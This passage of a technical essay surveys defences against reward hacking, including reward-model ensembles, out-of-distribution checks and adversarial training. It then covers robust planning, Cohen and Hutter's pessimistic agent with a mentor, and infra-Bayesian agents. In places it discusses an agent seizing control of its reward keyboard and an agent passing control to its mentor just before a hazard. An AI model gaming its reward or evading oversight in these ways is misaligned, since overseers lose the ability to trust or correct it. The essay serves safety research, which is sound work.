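| GRPO, one reward model | 1.27 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |

Both ensembles did worse than ordinary training with one reward model, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues found. This may be partly because the table records each method's best moment, so avoiding a later decline doesn't improve a method's result. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule beats the worst-case rule when the reward model ranks the answers correctly. But if the higher-scoring answer is the padded one, the regret rule gives that answer 75 percent of the time instead of 50.

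### Checks from outside the ensemble

Some researchers check whether an answer resembles the reward model's training data, a test that doesn't depend on the scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) flags an answer if it contains a word or word fragment that would not occur at that point in the preference data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a reward model that also labels each input as familiar or unfamiliar, so that developers can ignore its score on unfamiliar ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so its developers took the simpler precaution of using only prompts from the reward model's data.

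Such checks could trigger a fallback, but they would probably miss some of the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, so a single list is not unusual. Someone would have to look at many answers together to see that half of them had become lists.

Known correct answers are a stronger check. When Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 10 percent of the evaluator's prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and even 1 percent prevented most of the collapse. This is easy to do in mathematics, where a computer can compare answers. For advice or summaries, a developer might use another model as the outside judge, but Afrin and Shihab found that this can be unreliable. Two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer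 opposite answers.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on the language model's latest answers. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that this reduces over-optimization but does not eliminate it, and that the improvement begins to level off after three rounds.

### When disagreement is a warning

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts poor quality. The models differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary answers, the correlation between disagreement and gold quality was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. On answers from an adversary trained to get a high score from one model and a low score from the other, the correlation was −0.70.

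Large disagreement between the reward models is therefore a good reason to distrust a high score, but small differences are mostly noise. This is a reason to have the system discard the score or ask a person when disagreement passes a threshold, rather than penalise every slight difference. In adversarial training, adding about 1,000 of the adversary's answers to the preference data in each round produced reward models that could be trained against for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. But the adversary searched only for answers that the second model scored low, so it could not find errors that both models shared.

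Agreement among reward models is most informative when the models have different origins and the answers resemble their training data. Ensembles are known to underestimate uncertainty on answers far from that data, where all members may make the same error. Optimization moves the language model towards such answers. A cautious rule also steers it away from answers on which the reward models disagree, so the overrated answers that remain are increasingly those that every reward model overrates. Even if agreement was good evidence of quality before training, it can therefore be poor evidence afterwards.

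Single reward models have these weaknesses too, so the ensembles do not seem to have created them. The ensembles removed many errors made by individual members but not the errors the members share. They also add a danger, because developers may take the members' agreement as permission to search harder or to relax the KL penalty.

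## Agents that plan for the worst model they consider possible

Reward-model ensembles hedge across a few networks, one answer at a time. Other researchers have developed theories of agents that hedge across whole models of the world and plan many steps ahead. Even in the simplest choice such an agent could face, its decision depends heavily on which models it considers possible.

| Action | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
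|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | 2 | −100 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maxmin agent that considers only worlds 1 and 2 acts, because acting yields at least 2 in both. If its ambiguity set also contains world 3, acting could yield −100, so the agent stops. It would stop even if world 3 had a probability of one in a billion, or if acting there yielded −0.01 instead of −100.

For an expected-value agent that gives world 3 a probability of q and splits the rest equally between worlds 1 and 2, acting is worth

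$$6(1-q) - 100q = 6 - 106q,$$

which is positive as long as q is below about 5.7 percent. An agent that puts world 3 at 1 percent therefore acts, and loses 100 if world 3 is real. The maxmin agent doesn't need a good estimate of q, but someone still has to put world 3 on its list. If nobody does, both agents act and both lose 100.

### Planning many steps ahead

The standard model for a series of choices is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a, collects a reward r, and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1.

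In a *robust* Markov decision process, an imaginary opponent picks the transition probabilities from an ambiguity set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973, though most of the research dates from the mid-2000s onwards. In the simplest version, the value v of each state satisfies a worst-case Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_a\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

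The set 𝒫 with subscripts s and a contains the transition probabilities that the opponent may use when the agent takes action a in state s. To solve the equation, a computer starts with any guess for v, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls at least 100-fold in 44 rounds.

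This works only if the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. Researchers call this assumption *rectangularity*, because the ambiguity set is then a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Without it, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. In Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from one by Joel Goh and colleagues, the agent is rewarded at a single state, and a constraint links the transitions out of all the states. The opponent does best by sending the agent on a tour of every other state before it returns. Finding the worst case would therefore show whether such a tour exists, a problem already known to be hard. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even an approximate answer is NP-hard to find in general.

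Rectangularity makes planning feasible, but it lets the opponent combine events that can't occur together. Suppose a steady wind of unknown direction blows along a boat's route. Each leg takes one hour with the wind and three hours against it, so a round trip takes four hours whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set lets the opponent reverse the wind at the far end, so that both legs are against it and the trip takes six hours. A planner with fuel for five hours would therefore stay in port, even though the actual trip would take four.

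*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a shop orders stock. If the opponent can choose demand separately for each action, it makes demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Under a weaker form of the assumption, the opponent's choice can depend on the state but not on the action. If the shop can order one truckload or two, and demand could be either, tossing a coin then gives it an even chance of ordering the right amount whatever the opponent does. This is one reason the best robust policies sometimes involve randomness, which ordinary Markov decision processes never require.

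Other sets of possible models link the states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) uses a few shared factors that each influence many transitions, which makes the policy much less conservative and, under one further assumption, keeps the calculation efficient. Another model, "lightning does not strike twice", lets the opponent depart from a nominal model at most k times. The best policy depends on the current state and the number of departures so far. After the k-th departure, the agent plans as though the nominal model were exact. This follows from the assumption, but k departures give the agent more reason to doubt the nominal model.

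### What the guarantee covers

Designers usually build the ambiguity set around estimates from data. If the set has a 95 percent chance of containing the true transition probabilities, the policy has at least a 95 percent chance of doing as well as its worst-case value or better, a result Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. If the true probabilities lie outside the set, the guarantee puts no lower limit on performance. It also assumes that the true probabilities are fixed and that the list of states is right. If a pump can overheat but no state records its temperature, widening the intervals around the listed transition probabilities won't add overheating to the model.

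A robust planner may also have no reason to learn. In a simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. Either the left door always pays 1 and the right door pays nothing, or the reverse. Without memory, the agent can do no better than toss a coin each time, but with memory it can try one door and from then on choose whichever door pays. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and two steps per round, memory raises the guaranteed value from 2.4 to 4.3.

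The set can be widened to include every world in between, where the left door pays with probability p and the right one with probability 1 − p. In the worst of these, p is one half, so the doors are equally good and there is nothing to learn. No policy can guarantee more than tossing a coin does, so tossing a coin forever is again optimal under the maxmin rule. Widening the set has removed the agent's incentive to find out which world it is in, even though an agent that learned would do much better if p were 0.9. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if a rectangular set contains every mixture of its members, some policy that ignores the past is optimal.

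### A pessimist with a mentor

Robust planners of this kind need roughly accurate transition probabilities for every state, including the failures they are supposed to avoid. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, raised this objection and designed an agent that should avoid failures nobody has observed or described. It can hand any decision to a *mentor*, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent does the following:

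1. It updates the probabilities of a list of world-models by Bayes' rule. Each model predicts observations and rewards, and its predictions can depend on the whole history.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a number β. These models form the ambiguity set.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over that set. This worst case is the *pessimistic value*.
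4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the answer beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 70, 29 and 1 percent to worlds 1, 2 and 3 from the opening example. If β is 0.95, the set contains only worlds 1 and 2, so the agent's own policy is to act. Raising β to 0.995 adds world 3 to the set, and the agent's policy changes to stopping. The value of β therefore determines how improbable a world must be before the agent ignores it.

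Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a computer can recognize within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, by an action it chose itself, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

w_E is the prior probability of an imaginary "twin" of the true world. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. Evidence gathered before E therefore supports the twin as much as it supports the true model. If β is high enough to keep the twin in the ambiguity set, every plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan, or calls the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

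The required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is one in a million, keeping the bound at 1 percent requires β to be 0.99999999. A long period in which the mentor makes the decisions can help by raising the probabilities of both the true model and its twin. But however long it lasts, it doesn't change the ratio between them, which may be very unfavourable if E is complicated to describe.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is as reluctant to cause an unprecedented cure as an unprecedented disaster. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent still does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of it asking for help approaches zero. They give no limit on how long this takes. In a general environment, no limit on lost reward is possible, because some mistakes are irreversible and an agent may discover them only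 by making them.

They also describe, informally, how pessimism might stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the reward into a keyboard. The agent's data fit both a model in which reward is whatever number someone types and one in which reward is the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models possible would leave the keyboard alone, because the second model predicts a low reward for taking it.

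### If the truth is not on the list

All these proofs assume that the true world is one of the listed models. Cohen and Hutter can make that assumption fairly safe by listing every world whose probabilities a computer could approximate, but nobody can carry out the resulting calculation. They hope that practical approximations will keep the agent's good properties.

A practical agent would have a much shorter list, which would almost certainly leave out the true world. The proof depends on a true model seldom losing much of its probability, and the chance that this probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent. This bound does not hold for false models, so a model that is roughly right about a danger can lose almost all its probability to a rival that predicts everyday events slightly better but leaves the danger out. The rival then enters the ambiguity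 set and the useful model drops out.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that the true model will always be missing from those an agent considers, because the agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains itself and others at least as complex. Gelb illustrates the damage with a sequence of coin flips that goes one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time. An agent that assumes the coin has a fixed bias predicts each flip from the proportions so far. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that just came up, which won't appear at all in the next, longer run.

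A commenter on Gelb's post replied that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to simulate any of them. For example, one hypothesis might be that a function returns the size of the largest fully connected group in a network, and another that it returns the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general, but testing the function on a single fully connected network would show which hypothesis is true. Another commenter answered that such cases are contrived and that no practical list of hypotheses could include an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent in the open world, although it doesn't show how much harm an inexact description does.

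### Hypotheses that leave some things open

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor), presents their theory of *infra-Bayesianism* as a solution to the problem of missing hypotheses. A hypothesis in the theory can be a set of environments instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis "every odd-numbered coin flip is heads" includes every sequence that fits the rule, even those too complicated for the agent to compute, and gives no probabilities for the even-numbered flips. The agent values each policy by its worst expected result over the set, so it would bet on heads in odd rounds and decline to bet in even rounds.

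Gelb shows how this can protect an agent from a cleverer opponent. The opponent, Omega, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and picks one to ask. Bob, a Bayesian, can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he bets. But Omega can predict both Bob's guesses and the true answers. Three-quarters of the time, Bob would get at least one of the questions wrong, and Omega asks him that one. Bob therefore loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

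Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian player, makes no assumption about how Omega picks the question. For every way of betting, Ingrid's set of distributions contains one in which the bet loses money, so Ingrid declines. This caution requires that the set include a hostile Omega and that declining pay exactly zero under every distribution in the set.

Infra-Bayesianism also has its own rule for learning from observations, because a maxmin agent that updates in the obvious way can contradict its own plans. Suppose an alarm will ring with probability one half, and the agent considers two models.

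| What happens | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 10 | 0 |
| Alarm, then the agent acts | −2 | 6 |
| Alarm, then the agent stops | 0 | 0 |

In advance, a plan to act on the alarm is worth 4 under model A and 3 under model B, and a plan to stop is worth 5 and 0. The agent therefore plans to act. But if the alarm rings and the agent looks only at what can still happen, acting could cost 2 and stopping costs nothing, so it stops. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this reversal by keeping, for each model, the value of the possibilities that did not occur. Each member of the set becomes a probability distribution μ with a weight λ and a constant b, and the agent values a payoff f at

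$$\min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)}\ \big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big).$$

After the alarm, λ is one half for both models, and b is 5 for A and 0 for B. Acting is still worth 3 and stopping is still worth 0, so the agent keeps to its plan. In this example the consistent agent is also less cautious, since it accepts a possible loss of 2.

### What infra-Bayesian guarantees require

In this theory, a hypothesis describes a set of possible environments and is true if the set contains the real one. This is a much weaker condition than describing the real environment exactly. An agent succeeds if, in the long run, it does nearly as well as the best worst case it could have guaranteed by knowing from the start which hypothesis was true. It must also be able to learn which hypothesis is true without first making an irreversible mistake.

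Partial hypotheses can specify very little. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes a kind with one recommended action in each state. Under such a hypothesis, the reward from that action plus a score for the next state will average at least some stated amount, and anything may happen after the other actions. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's introduction to the subject, describes another kind, which groups detailed states into coarser ones. If a machine succeeds 90 percent of the time when new and 60 percent when worn, a coarse model could leave out wear and allow any rate from 60 to 90 percent. A plan that is good enough at 60 percent then works whether the machine is new or worn.

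A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true but guarantees less. "Anything can happen" is always true, but it gives every action, including stopping, the same worst case, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. A useful hypothesis has to make some definite claims, and critics can reasonably doubt whether an agent could do well in a complicated world without relying on many such claims.

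If every hypothesis is false, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent can lose wherever its hypotheses make definite predictions. Suppose it has learned that odd-numbered flips are heads, and someone swaps the coin. It still declines to bet on even-numbered flips, but it bets on the odd-numbered ones and loses. An agent that leaves more open has fewer ways to be wrong than one with a single detailed model, but the predictions it does make are no safer.

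### The first working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In the main test, the agent repeatedly chose between an option that paid 1 unit 70 percent of the time and one that paid 1 unit 30 percent of the time. In the "risky" world, but not the "safe" one, the better-paying option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to the two worlds and prepared for both, while the Bayesian agents started with a fixed probability that the world was risky. The table gives results for agents that always picked the option that looked best. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

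| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Hedging greatly reduced the harm from a badly wrong probability, but in mostly safe worlds it led to a median regret equal to choosing the worse option 99 times. Both the safe and the risky world were always in the infra-Bayesian agent's set. The experiment therefore tests how an agent fares when it misjudges a danger it knows about, as in the opening example with q set too low, and not when the danger is missing from its set.

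In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the agent knows only that one slot machine pays between 30 and 70 percent of the time and another between 40 and 80 percent, and that the rates may change at every step. It always plays the second machine, whose worst rate is higher. Even if the first machine keeps paying more, the agent doesn't switch, because an adversary could lower that machine's rate as soon as it did. They consider this correct, and it is if the rates stay within those ranges. But an agent that ignores its results would also keep playing the second machine if that machine paid only 10 percent of the time.

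Their agent handles only problems with a few hypotheses, a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. Its worst-case regret grows in proportion to time, though more slowly than that of the agents they compared it with.

### Protection against worlds that are not on the list

A hedging agent can nevertheless be safe in a world it never considered. If it chooses action a*, it gets at least its guaranteed value in every world w for which

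$$V(a^*, w) \ \ge\ \min_{m \in M} V(a^*, m),$$

whether or not w belongs to the ambiguity set M. The set doesn't have to contain the truth. It only has to contain some model that is at least as bad for the chosen action as the truth is.

The strongest argument that hedging could produce caution everywhere is that Cohen and Hutter's imaginary twins contain no information about what would really go wrong. A model in which all reward ends when a certain valve opens protects equally against an explosion, a flood and a failure nobody has thought of, because it makes opening the valve look bad. Such crude pessimistic models are easy to write down, so an agent with limited computing power might be able to hold many of them. The COLD forest's limit on patch size gives similar protection.

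In a complicated world, almost every action is new in some respect. For example, nobody has opened this valve on this date with this reading on the gauge. If the set contained a twin for every such novelty, every plan would have a worst case of zero and the agent would never act without its mentor. The cutoff β prevents this by dropping improbable models, which in most priors are the ones that take longest to describe. The agent is therefore cautious about dangers it can describe briefly in its own terms, but a model of a disaster that needs a long description can be dropped along with the twins for irrelevant novelties.

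Developers also have a reason to choose a cutoff that narrows the set until the agent is useful. Cohen and Hutter mention an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and Aryal and colleagues' agent lost far more than its rival in safe worlds. Developers can see those losses every day, but they see no benefit from protection against an unlisted danger until the danger occurs.

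Computational limits narrow the set of models further, because a planner needs a set with a convenient form, such as a rectangular set over a fixed list of states. Entropy-based sets leave out any outcome to which their reference model assigns zero probability, and models trained on the same data may share an error. In each case, the set can have many members and wide intervals but still contain no model that predicts a bad result from the action that matters.

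Learning could correct some of this. If the true world is on Cohen and Hutter's list, all the leading models eventually predict correctly along the path the agent follows. They can still be wrong about actions the agent never tries, so a danger can stay misjudged for as long as the agent avoids it, which is harmless until something changes the agent's plans.

### When the agent should stop or ask

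Stopping is a good fallback only if it is acceptable in worlds that the agent doesn't model. Ingrid's refusal is worth zero because the rules of the game set that value. Suppose the opening example had a world 4 in which acting gains 10 and stopping loses 200, as when a ship shuts down its engine in a storm. A maxmin agent that considers all four worlds acts, because its worst possible loss is then 100 rather than 200. If world 3 is real, the agent loses 100, which it would have avoided by considering only the first three worlds. So adding a world to the set can make an agent less cautious. Leaving world 4 out is no safer, since the agent then stops and loses 200 if world 4 is real.

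When an agent asks a mentor for help, its safety depends partly on the mentor. Cohen and Hutter assume that the mentor won't cause the catastrophe, which may be reasonable for a person doing familiar work. But they warn that a mentor who would never stumble into a dangerous series of actions may still fail to recognize one. Their agent therefore relies on its own pessimism to avoid disasters and uses the mentor mainly to learn what is worth doing.

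The agent also needs to recognize when to ask for help. In Cohen and Hutter's design, both sides of the comparison in step 4 come from the agent's own world-models. If all the probable models overrate a plan in the same way, its pessimistic value is high and the agent does not ask. The Ariane 5's backup computer had the same weakness. The agent also asks less often as it gains experience, so it may be acting alone when the world changes.

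A trigger could instead depend on how badly the models have been predicting. In Gelb's coin sequence, the agent that assumes a fixed bias would assign a probability of about 1 in 50,000 to ten tails in a row right after the run of 256 heads. If it checked for such surprises, it could suspect its models within ten flips, whereas it would need to see 171 tails in a row before it forecast tails to be as likely as heads. This check helps only if the agent can survive the early surprises, and it gives no warning of a disaster that happens on the first attempt.

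The agent must also hand control to the mentor while the mentor can still change the outcome. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, but heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. If the mentor made every choice, an observer watching for a bias towards heads would probably never become 99 percent certain of one. With the agent in charge, the observer eventually reaches that certainty however high β is, because the agent learns to favour heads.

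Yet under the theorem on unprecedented events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never makes the choice that takes the observer past 99 percent. Both results can hold only if the mentor nearly always makes that choice. The agent's choices bring the count close to the threshold, and one of the mentor's fair tosses crosses it. A bias towards heads is harmless, but an agent could approach a real hazard in the same way and hand control to the mentor one step before the disaster.
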